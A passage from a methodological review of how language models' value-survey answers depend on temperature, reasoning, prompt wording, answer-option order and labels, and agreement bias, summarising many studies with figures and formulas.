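| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampled answers were closer to the human average in all eight comparisons. For scale, the distance between American and British respondents was 0.009, and the largest distance between any two countries in the study, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral was about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another when its answers were sampled, but much further from them than Germans are from Iranians when it used greedy decoding. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the decoding method.

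Part of the gap arises because a greedy answer is always a whole number and a human average usually isn't. On the leisure question, Americans who chose an answer averaged about 1.73, which a model can match with a mixture of "1" and "2" but not with either alone. Each conversation also included all the questions, so an unusual early answer could influence later ones. Greedy decoding produced only one such series of answers, while sampling produced many. The experiment therefore compares two complete procedures that differ in more than temperature.

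Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, isolated the effect of temperature more cleanly. They read the probabilities of the answer options and applied the temperature formula to them, so random draws didn't affect the results. They tried to predict average answers to the World Values Survey in ten countries, using personas built from real respondents' values as well as simpler prompts, such as one that asks the model to answer as a typical human. Lowering the temperature below the default of 1 increased the error with every type of prompt, including at T = 0.3, which an earlier study had used.

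Raising the temperature wasn't a full solution either. The models' answers were less varied than people's, and a higher temperature adds variety but moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here rₖ is the number attached to option k, and β is a constant that tilts the distribution towards one end of the scale. For each question, the researchers choose β so that the mean stays where it was at T = 1. They can then adjust the spread to match human answers without moving the mean. This is useful for simulating a population but less relevant to default values, because there's no reason one model's answers should vary as much as a whole country's.

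Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found the same pattern in the small model Phi-3-mini. They gave the model personas, had it answer World Values Survey questions and measured the distance from human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. As the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the distance fell from 0.235 to 0.213 for the model with personas, and from 0.223 to 0.192 for versions of the model trained on Reddit posts by particular groups of people.

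Higher temperatures also produced markedly more replies that matched none of the options. The researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise and report that their broader conclusions held at every setting they tried. Even at 0.9, the model without a persona gave only one distinct answer across 500 attempts on 10 of the 193 questions.

More varied answers aren't always better. In an older experiment, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*) asked GPT-3.5 whether short texts were offensive or abusive. They drew ten answers per text at temperatures of about 0, 0.8 and 2, then compared the proportion of each answer with the judgements of several people. They measured the gap on a scale from 0, for identical proportions, to 2.

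In a dataset where people agreed unanimously on 42% of the texts, the gap between the model's answers and people's shrank from 0.51 at the lowest temperature to 0.44 at the highest. In another, where people were unanimous on 86% of the texts, the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.20. These are judgements about texts, not values, but they suggest that a higher temperature brings a model's answers closer to people's only when people are divided, because it makes the model's answers more divided too.

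### Evidence that it makes little difference

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, came to a different conclusion. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models complete questionnaires about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. The human data came from 263 employees, who each answered 68 questions. The researchers scored similarity to the human data from 0 to 1, combining measures of the distribution of answers, the correlations between them, the reliability of the scales, the differences between groups, and whether attitudes appear to affect performance through engagement.

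The temperature test covered five models at six settings from 0 to 1.5, with 30 simulated employees in each run. The temperature changed for only three of the models, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 stayed at their defaults throughout. These two served as an accidental control. Their similarity scores still varied between runs, by 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4, which shows how much variation chance alone can produce in samples of this size.

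Among the models whose temperature did change, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores varied by 0.03 and Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.10, both within that range. Qwen 3.5's scores varied by 0.15 but showed no steady trend, with the highest at T = 0 and the lowest at T = 0.7. The researchers conclude that temperature has a negligible effect compared with the choice of model, the detail in the profile and the way the questions are presented.

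That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test allows. The scores of all 37 models in the main experiment ranged only from 0.59 to 0.81, so chance variation of 0.12 is more than half of that range. A moderate effect of temperature could easily go unnoticed in runs of 30. The result does make a large and consistent effect on this score unlikely, at least for these three models.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used a much larger sample of 39,820 choices that 1,991 Chilean adults had made between policy proposals. They gave nine open models each person's age, sex and political position and asked them to make the same choices at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The share of choices that matched the real person's ranged from 51.0% to 57.1% across all models and settings. Temperature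 changed this share by at most 1.2 percentage points for any one model.

Other results from the same experiment changed more with temperature. The researchers used the choices to build a map of how people's preferences relate to each other, then measured the distance between the average left-wing and right-wing participants. In the largest Qwen model, this distance was 59.4% of the human figure at T = 0 and 37.8% at T = 0.7. In the largest Ministral model, it rose from 8.6% to 25.9%. Some of this change may come from the mapping method, because in other parts of the study the distance depended on the calculation's random starting point. Still, a researcher who looked only at the matching choices would have missed these changes.

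### How both findings can be true

Temperature affects some of the outcomes these studies measure far more than others. It changes the shape of the model's answer distribution, which directly changes the distance between that distribution and a human one. It also shifts the mean score if the model's distribution is lopsided, but it doesn't change the most likely answer to a one-token question.

Changing the temperature can change many of a model's answers but barely affect how often they match individual people's choices. Suppose 57% of people choose proposal A over B, and a model chooses A 80% of the time, regardless of who it's simulating. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.43, or 54.2%. At T = 0 the model always chooses A, so a fifth of its answers change, but agreement rises by only 2.8 points, to 57%.

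The effect of temperature also depends on how certain the model is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined repeated answers to the statement "I don't like changes" on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 mini answered "2" in 552 of 560 draws, with a mean of 1.99, so taking only the most likely answer would have moved the mean by 0.01. The same step moved the mean by 0.90 in the worked example above, where the model was unsure. Instruction-tuned models are often very certain of their answers to survey questions, and for those answers the choice between T = 0 and T = 1 has little effect.

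The most important difference for default values is the use of personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, like Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, gave the model a profile for each simulated person, so the answers vary between people even at T = 0. In the example about disliking change, repeated draws for the same profile had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, while the average answers for different profiles had a standard deviation of 0.55, so most of the variation came from the prompts.

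A neutral carrier prompt has no profiles, so if the wording stays fixed and each item has its own conversation, almost all the variation in answers comes from random draws, which T = 0 removes. Evidence that temperature hardly matters in a simulated population is therefore not a reason to ignore it in a study of default values. The studies that found larger effects don't show how much it matters for default values either, since most of them measured closeness to human answers, and a model's default can be measured correctly even if it is far from human opinion at every temperature.

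### When researchers cannot set the temperature

Several leading models no longer let users adjust temperature, according to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. They requested T = 0.7 for all 37 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 ran at its provider's default because the setting is deprecated for that model. The GPT-5 models also ran at their default, but because the researchers' own software kept them there. That alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's interface would have accepted another value.

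For these models, "fixed temperature" can only mean that the researcher used the provider's default. The provider may not publish that value, may change it in an update, and may use a different one from its competitors. If a paper reports T = 0.7 for every model, some of the models may have run at another setting. Older studies that used T = 0 are also harder to extend, because a difference between an old model and a new one may come from the change in decoding.

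Researchers can still draw repeated answers at the default setting and report their distribution, which reflects what people using the model at that setting would see. The number of draws needed depends on the study's design. It's also worth checking that a requested temperature has any effect. If a model's one-token answers to an item split almost evenly at T = 0, the interface probably isn't applying the requested temperature.

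Models that reason before answering are also harder to measure, even if they accept a temperature setting. The temperature applies to every token of the reasoning, and the final answer depends on that reasoning. Once the reasoning is finished, one answer may have nearly all the probability, even if another run would have produced a different one. To measure how much the answers vary, a researcher has to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning.

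When a model reasons before it answers, T = 0 may not give the most likely answer. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about leisure in three ways, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first always leads to "very important", and the other two always lead to "rather important". Greedy decoding (T = 0) always takes the first and returns "very important", although sampling at T = 1 would return "rather important" 60% of the time.

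Something like this may have happened in Libovický's experiment. When Mistral and Qwen reasoned before answering, their distance from the human average at least doubled with greedy decoding but shrank with sampling. The other two models didn't follow this pattern.

Reasoning effort can also change the answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models and found clear shifts in two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average standardised differences were 0.37 and 0.31, compared with about 0.09 from rerunning a model. These were also the two models that stayed at their default temperature throughout, so recording only the temperature would leave out a setting that changes their answers.

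## How much do the answers change when the prompt is reworded?

A measurement at a fixed temperature still uses only one wording. Researchers test how much that wording matters by rewording the prompt and measuring paraphrase consistency, the share of an item's reworded versions that receive the same answer. The share of answers that change ranges from a few per cent to more than half, largely because researchers reword different parts of the prompt.

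### Instruction, item and meaning

The leisure question can illustrate three kinds of rewording.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Read the question and choose one of the options. | Please select the answer that fits best. |
| The item, with the same meaning | How important is leisure time in life? | How much does leisure time matter in life? |
| The item, with an unnoticed change of meaning | How important is leisure time in life? | How important is it to make time for leisure? |

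Rewording the instruction can move the whole profile in one direction, because the instruction accompanies every item. Rewording an item affects only that item's score, and over a long questionnaire such effects may partly cancel out. In the last row, the paraphrase "make time for" turns a rating of leisure into advice about how to live. A retired person with plenty of free time might consider leisure very important but see no need to make time for it. If a model's answer changes here, the change may reflect the difference in meaning, in which case counting it as inconsistency would underestimate the model's consistency.

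Careful checking makes paraphrases less likely to change a question's meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 write paraphrases and then read all the English ones themselves. They found three that subtly changed the meaning among 657 on controversial topics. In one pair, the first version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility.

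Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used a stricter procedure for 285 short scenarios. They told a model to reword each one while keeping every fact, number and option. Two other models then separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the task's constraints, was natural English and really differed in wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that failed any of these criteria, which left 262. The last criterion matters because near-copies would make a model look more consistent than it is.

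Some rewordings openly favor a particular answer. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compared how Google's model PaLM answered "How important is religion in your life?", "How unimportant is religion in your life?" and two versions containing both words. Similar variants of a question about family produced divergent answers from another Google model, LaMDA. Both tests date from 2022. Johnson says the family variants mean nearly the same thing, but "how unimportant" suggests that a low rating is expected, which could easily influence people's answers too.

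### Seven changes to the same question

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing the prompt affects models' answers more on questions about values than on questions with a correct answer. The study used instruction-tuned models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). Three of its datasets were objective: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science questions) and CulturalBench-Easy (a test of cultural knowledge). The three subjective ones were the Political Compass Test, ValueBench (a set of value statements) and items from the World Values Survey.

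Every prompt was a forced choice, and the researchers used T = 0 throughout. For each item i and each kind of change, they computed a consistency ratio:

Cᵢ = max n(y) / N

Here n(y) is the number of versions that received answer y, and N is the number of valid versions. If ten versions of the leisure question receive the answer "2" seven times, "1" twice and "3" once, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the answer never changed. With four options the ratio can't fall below 0.25, because the most common answer must account for at least a quarter of the valid versions.

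Averaged over all seven kinds of change, consistency was 0.849 for the objective datasets and 0.787 for the subjective ones.

| Kind of change | What the researchers did | Objective | Subjective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Replaced selected words | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| Logical equivalence | Used an equivalent form of the instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Spelling | Added small mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
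| Paraphrase | Rewrote the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Layout | Changed spacing, separators or capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| Option labels | Replaced letters with numbers or symbols | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Option order | Reversed, rotated or swapped the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |

Option order had by far the largest effect, and a model that always chose the same position in the list would score very badly on that test. Changes to the words had much less effect. The average over the first four rows is about 0.94 for objective questions and 0.92 for subjective ones. The last three rows account for roughly four-fifths of the overall gap between the two question types. Answers to value questions are therefore less stable mainly when the layout or the presentation of the options changes, and only slightly less stable when the wording does.

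These figures mostly measure the effect of rewording the carrier prompt. In this study, "paraphrase" means a new version of the instruction, so 0.913 doesn't show how the answers would change if someone reworded the leisure question itself. The ratio also reflects only which option leads, not its probability. In a two-option question, a rewording that lowers the leading option from 51% to 49% changes the answer, but one that lowers it from 95% to 55% doesn't. A model that knows the answer to a science question probably gives it a large lead, which could by itself make objective questions look more stable.

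Kamal and colleagues name the model families but not the exact versions or sizes, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to large models, and the study would be difficult to repeat. The statistics for each dataset across all models are identical to those for Gemma alone, presumably by mistake, but the averages in the table don't depend on them.

### When the instruction has a larger effect

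In Faulborn and colleagues' study of political lean, changing the instruction sometimes changed which side a model appeared to be on. They used three versions of each of 89 political statements (the original, a rewording and a political opposite). They put each of ten openings before every version, which made 30 prompts per statement. The openings ranged from no instruction at all to a request for a rating from 1 to 5.

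The smallest Llama 2 base model scored as moderately left-wing when the prompt opened with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and as strongly right-wing when it opened with "Please respond to the provided statement". The instruction-tuned version of the same model leaned left with the second opening. No opening moved the instruction-tuned models to the right side of the scale, but the size of their lean varied. GPT-3.5 was the most sensitive of the instruction-tuned models and generally moved further left when the prompt included an instruction. GPT-4 was almost neutral when the prompt asked for an opinion. The opening that asked for a rating caused larger shifts than the others.

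The base models' scores are uncertain because many of their replies were unusable. The openings also differ in meaning. Two of them ask the model whether the statement is true, which is an odd question about a policy preference. The political statements and their opposites aren't exact negations. One original statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, while its opposite calls it "crucial" to have a democratic leader who cooperates with parliament. A person could reject the first without finding the second crucial. Still, the gap between "give your opinion" and "please respond" is hard to dismiss on these grounds, since an ordinary study could use either opening.

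*The Greatest Good Benchmark* gives narrower evidence on the same point. It tested six instructions for rating moral statements on a seven-point scale by giving GPT-3.5 one statement ten times with each instruction at T = 0. The difference in answers between instructions was statistically significant (p = 0.022) on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether some groups rank higher than others.

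However, the six instructions share almost all their wording. They differ in whether the scale uses words or numbers and in which end comes first, so the test mostly measures the effect of changing the answer options. It also covers only one model and one statement, and ten replies to the same prompt at T = 0 are hardly independent observations. The researchers therefore sensibly averaged over the six instructions in the main study.

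In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared several parts of the prompt in one experiment. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered as five different personas, which were the intended source of variation in the answers. The researchers also wrote or collected five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols. All the combinations together make 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item.

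They read the probabilities of the five answers and compared prompts with the Wasserstein distance. This measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over the answers k

F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities that the answer is k or lower under the first and second prompts. Suppose one wording of the leisure question gives the four answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and another gives 0.25, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10. A probability of 0.20 has moved one step, from the first answer to the second, so the distance is 0.20.

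On the main questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, answers to two prompts with the same persona and supposedly the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or persona.

Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. Their summary figure is the share that comes from the four parts that shouldn't matter:

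artifact share = V(wording and symbols) / [V(wording and symbols) + V(persona)]

If the personas explained 30% of the variation and the other four parts together explained 40%, the artifact share would be 40/70, or 57%. The personas explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share was above 50% for some items, meaning that the choice of prompt influenced the answers more than the persona did.

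This is worrying for small models, though the design may exaggerate the problem. The personas are short portraits that may contain nothing about the trait being measured, so a weak persona effect is partly to be expected. The instructions also aren't fully equivalent. One describes the task as a psychological evaluation, and another includes a sample question about liking to spend time with others, which could easily affect the answer to a following item about being talkative.

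A study of default values has no personas, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to it. The comparison between instruction and item still seems relevant, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found something similar in larger models. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

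In a test with 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Each of these two figures comes from 100 posts and could be off by several points, but the gap between the models is large.

When the researchers removed the instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of these changes are probably measurement error, because another model had to infer each verdict from free-form advice, and two human judges who labelled such replies agreed on only about two-thirds of them.

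### Evidence that larger models are fairly consistent

Moore and colleagues tested whether models are as inconsistent as earlier work had suggested, and found that the larger ones mostly weren't. The larger models included GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and 3. The dataset has more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in four languages. For each question, they compared the model's answer probabilities across paraphrases, using a measure that is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between two answers.

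Eighty-one people also answered English questions on controversial American topics, each answering every paraphrase of the same question. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as these people, or more consistent. Chat models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

Topics differed most when the researchers compared related questions instead of paraphrases. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and about 0 on women's rights. Not all of the euthanasia score reflects inconsistency, since someone can consider euthanasia immoral and still want it legal. The human participants' scores also varied a lot by topic.

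Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than their tuned versions in most comparisons, which seems to contradict Faulborn and colleagues. However, Moore and colleagues paraphrased the question and measured the probability of each answer option, while Faulborn and colleagues changed the instruction and labelled free-text answers. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will look consistent when measured by option probabilities, even though it favours no answer.

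Newer models have also given mostly consistent answers when researchers reworded the item but not the instruction. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions in which values conflict, replacing between 20% and 100% of the words in the phrases that expressed a value. At every level of replacement, the models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when given the original prompt again. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and replacing more words had almost no effect. Wording may still have a small effect, since 9% would be three times the rate for repeated prompts.

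The paraphrases that Li and colleagues carefully checked had little effect on the models' answers. In their scenarios, a model must choose between helping a person or animal at low risk and saving an object that is about to be damaged, such as a watercolour left in the rain. They tested the original and reworded versions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13. The share of replies that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

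For Jev, the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test could have missed a substantial effect. A large shift in one direction is unlikely for the other three models. For any model, individual answers can change in ways that cancel out and leave the overall share the same.

When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to the Reddit posts, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, 7.5% of verdicts changed. They consider this within the noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of posts when they judged the same text three times. This comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because the 8.3% counts a post if any of the three verdicts differs, whereas each edited post has only one chance to differ from the majority. A fourth identical run would probably have differed from the majority on about 3% of posts, so the edits themselves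 may have changed a few verdicts.

Retelling a post in the first or third person, without the forum's jargon, had a much larger effect, changing 24.3% of verdicts. The researchers describe these versions as preserving the underlying conflict. But a third-person version no longer identifies the person asking as the one who may be at fault. This arguably changes the meaning, as does replacing "your life" with "human life" in a survey item.

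The recent results that look most reassuring come from decisions in concrete situations. They may not apply fully to questionnaires, which *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found more sensitive to prompt wording than such decisions. Together, the studies suggest that a recent large model will usually give the same answer when the item is faithfully reworded, but they give much less reason to expect the same answer when the instruction or the answer format changes.

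### How much consistency is enough?

There is no agreed threshold for how much change is too much. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* set one and discarded 5 of its 30 scores because the answers varied too much, but it chose the cut-off by looking at a chart. A better starting point is the repeat rate, which is how often the answers change when the same prompt is run again. If a model changes 8% of its answers when the prompt is reworded and the repeat rate is 7%, the wording adds little. If the repeat rate is 1%, most of the 8% is due to the wording.

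The comparison with people is attractive because researchers already accept human surveys even though people answer inconsistently. However, Moore and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours the models, because they recorded a model's probabilities but only a person's final choice. Someone who leans 60–40 towards "yes" may say "yes" to one paraphrase and "no" to the next, which counts as a complete reversal. A model with the same lean would be recorded at 60% both times and look perfectly consistent. People who see several versions of one question may remember their earlier answers, though, which would make them look more consistent.

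Even if a fair comparison showed that a model was as consistent as a typical person, its score would be less reliable than the survey's, because a survey doesn't depend on any one person. In a sample of 1,200 people, individual inconsistencies largely cancel out, although a wording that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction still distorts the average. A model is in effect one respondent, so asking it 1,200 times with the same prompt repeats whatever effect the wording has.

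The level of consistency required also depends on the claim. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a rewording changes ten of the answers. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the overall share of "yes" will typically move by about three percentage points, which may be acceptable for a general profile. If all ten go from "no" to "yes", it moves by ten points. If a claim is about leisure alone and only one question covers leisure, consistent answers to the other 99 don't support it. Comparing two models also requires more consistency when they differ by five points than when they differ by forty.

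Some inconsistency may be desirable. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore argues that a model can be called biased only if it answers similarly in varied circumstances, but also that models should often express a range of views. Both points are reasonable, but a model whose answer depends on the wording doesn't necessarily offer any one user a range of views, because one user may get a firm "yes" and another a firm "no" without either knowing about the other's answer.

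High consistency isn't enough to show that a measurement is valid, because a model can achieve it by ignoring the question. Schwager and colleagues found that some parts of the prompt had almost no effect on their smallest Llama model, which they interpret as a failure to process those parts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), extra training roughly halved how often a model's moral verdict changed when the options were reversed, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But it barely changed how often the model sided with whichever party told the story, which went from 45.3% of cases to 44.0%.

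A researcher can detect empty consistency by including a version with the opposite meaning, as the medical study did by reversing what the patient wanted. For the leisure item, the researcher could ask whether the model agrees with "Leisure time is important in life" and with "Leisure time is unimportant in life". A model that agrees with both is consistent, but its answers are very weak evidence of how much it values leisure.

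## How much depends on the order, labels and direction of the answer options?

Three tendencies can look like values in a model's answers. A model that agrees with two opposite statements may tend to agree with whatever it reads. A model may also favour an answer because of its position in the list or its label, such as the letter "A".

### Asking in both orders

Suppose a researcher asks whether leisure or work should come first in life, and a model with no view on the matter picks the first option 70% of the time. If the prompt always lists leisure first, the model appears to favour leisure. A thousand replies would make the figure of 70% look very precise, but it would still have nothing to do with leisure. Counterbalancing, which means asking in both orders and averaging, removes the effect:

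| Order of the options | Chooses leisure | Chooses work |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure first | 70% | 30% |
| Work first | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The correction is slightly less exact when the model has a preference. Suppose it would choose leisure 80% of the time if position had no effect, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that first place multiplies an option's odds by 7/3, as in the table, while second place divides them by the same amount. The model chooses leisure 90% of the time when it comes first and 63% when it comes second. The average is 77%, a little too close to 50%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability would recover the 80%.

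Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but rotating the list takes only four orders to put each option in every position once. Rotation would scramble a rating scale, so researchers tend to reverse the scale instead, which corrects less. Under reversal, a model that always picks the second of four answers would split evenly between "rather important" and "not very important". Its average would be the midpoint, which is right for a model with no view, but it would look moderate because it never gave extreme answers.

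### Position or label?

Reversing the options while the letters stay in place changes both the position and the letter of each option. Averaging over the two orders corrects for both changes but doesn't show which one mattered. To separate the two effects, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) also shuffled the letters, so that "B" could come before "A". Both position and label affected the answers to most questions, and the label effect was more common.

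The researchers suspected that small models favoured "A" because so many English sentences begin with that word. When they replaced "B" with "I", which is even more common at the start of a sentence, the small models favoured "I". With less common letters such as "R" and "S", the preference for particular labels weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew. Neutral labels therefore don't remove the need to vary the order of the options.

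The favoured letter also varies between models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment with a balanced set of 1,000 questions in which one Llama model chose "A" most often (34.6%) and GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often (32.3%). If a study always lists the options in the same order, a difference like this between two models can be mistaken for a difference in values.

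### What was left after the adjustment

In their main experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over different orders of the options. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers using entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even split.

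Before the adjustment, the spread of answers depended much more on the model than on the question. A base model's answers were spread about as widely on a person's sex, where Americans split almost evenly, as on whether the person had given birth in the past year, where most say no. After the adjustment, base models of every size were close to an even split on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

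If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will most resemble whichever human group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, among others, and these groups gave some of the most even answers in the survey.

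The census questions are an odd test of values, however, because they ask for facts about an unspecified person. An even split is a sensible answer to a question about that person's sex. The opinion surveys are more relevant, but the researchers didn't run OpenAI's models on them because of the cost.

### Do models share human response biases?

People are also affected by the order of the options, and tend to favour early ones in a written list and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for this bias and four others found in people, including the tendency to agree. It compared the models' answers to 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, drawing 50 answers to each version. Some of the alterations were only misspellings, which barely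 affect people.

No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to misspellings. The chat versions of Llama 2 were less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that influence people, but more sensitive to misspellings. Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier studies instead of testing people themselves, so they could compare the direction of the effects but not their size.

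In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found a more uniform pattern in nine somewhat newer models. They asked 62 World Values Survey questions 25 times in each of several versions. When they reversed the scale, all nine models became more likely to choose the option that had moved from first place to last. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often, which means it chose that option at most 5% of the time when it came first.

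Rupprecht and colleagues labelled the options with numbers, so the preference they found for the last option may not contradict the earlier preference for "A". When they reversed the order, "1: Very important" became "5: Very important". The option moved to last place and also gained a higher number, so the models may partly have favoured high numbers. The direction of the bias in one study therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another.

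Larger models were generally more stable in this study, although adding a middle option moved their answers towards the centre. Changing the option order also reduced consistency more than any other change in Kamal and colleagues' comparison.

### Recent models and the limits of counterbalancing

The order of the options now has little effect on leading models when a question has a correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in the American law school admission test. Leading models such as GPT-5 changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25% to 30%. The small models' changes didn't favour any position, which suggests that they were often guessing.

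Some recent models still answer value questions mainly according to an option's letter or position. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two defensible options, and sampled 20 answers per dilemma in each option order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. "B" stood for a different option in each order, so averaging the two orders gave each option exactly 50%. This counterbalancing made the model look neutral when its answers in effect depended only on the letter or position.

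The researchers call a dilemma position-locked if the same letter wins in both orders. If a model is equally likely to pick either letter, one letter wins outright in 20 draws about 82% of the time. Both orders therefore have a winner about 68% of the time, and the winners match in half of those cases, so about 34% of dilemmas would be locked by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11, both more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be chance.

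These results also depended on how the researchers accessed the models. Opus's locked share was 61% when they first used it through the software that comes with a subscription. It fell to 39% when they switched to the developer interface, and to 22% when they also enabled reasoning. DeepSeek's share fell from 100% to 22% when they changed the connection and enabled reasoning. Reasoning can't explain the whole change in Opus, because the drop from 61% to 39% occurred without it. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus used it for only about 18% of its answers.

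Won and colleagues summarise how decided a model is with an index:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers that favour one side of a dilemma, averaged over both orders of the options. The index is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma. Opus scored 0.34 through the subscription software and 0.66 through the developer interface, so a researcher who had used only the subscription software would have reported weak preferences.

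The exact shares are uncertain with only 18 dilemmas, but a researcher can easily check whether a model is locked onto one letter by reporting, next to the average, how often the model picks the same letter in both orders. Scherrer and colleagues compare uncertainty within and between question forms for a similar purpose. Clear disagreements between models are fairly safe evidence, because a locked model averages about 50% and can't clearly favor either side. Choosing the opposite side of some dilemmas accounted for 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and five of the other models.

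### Agreeing with whatever the statement claims

To correct for a tendency to agree, a questionnaire needs some statements that express the opposite view. Psychologists call these reverse-worded items, and the others forward-worded. Changing the order of "agree" and "disagree" doesn't correct for this tendency.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an early test, used forward-worded and reverse-worded items from a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. It rescored the reverse-worded items so that a high number always meant more of the trait, then subtracted their average score from that of the forward-worded items. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means that the models agreed too readily.

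In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. For example, Braun asked whether a clause is "valid" or "void", whether it is valid, and whether the model disagrees that it is valid. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether or not "no" means disagreement.

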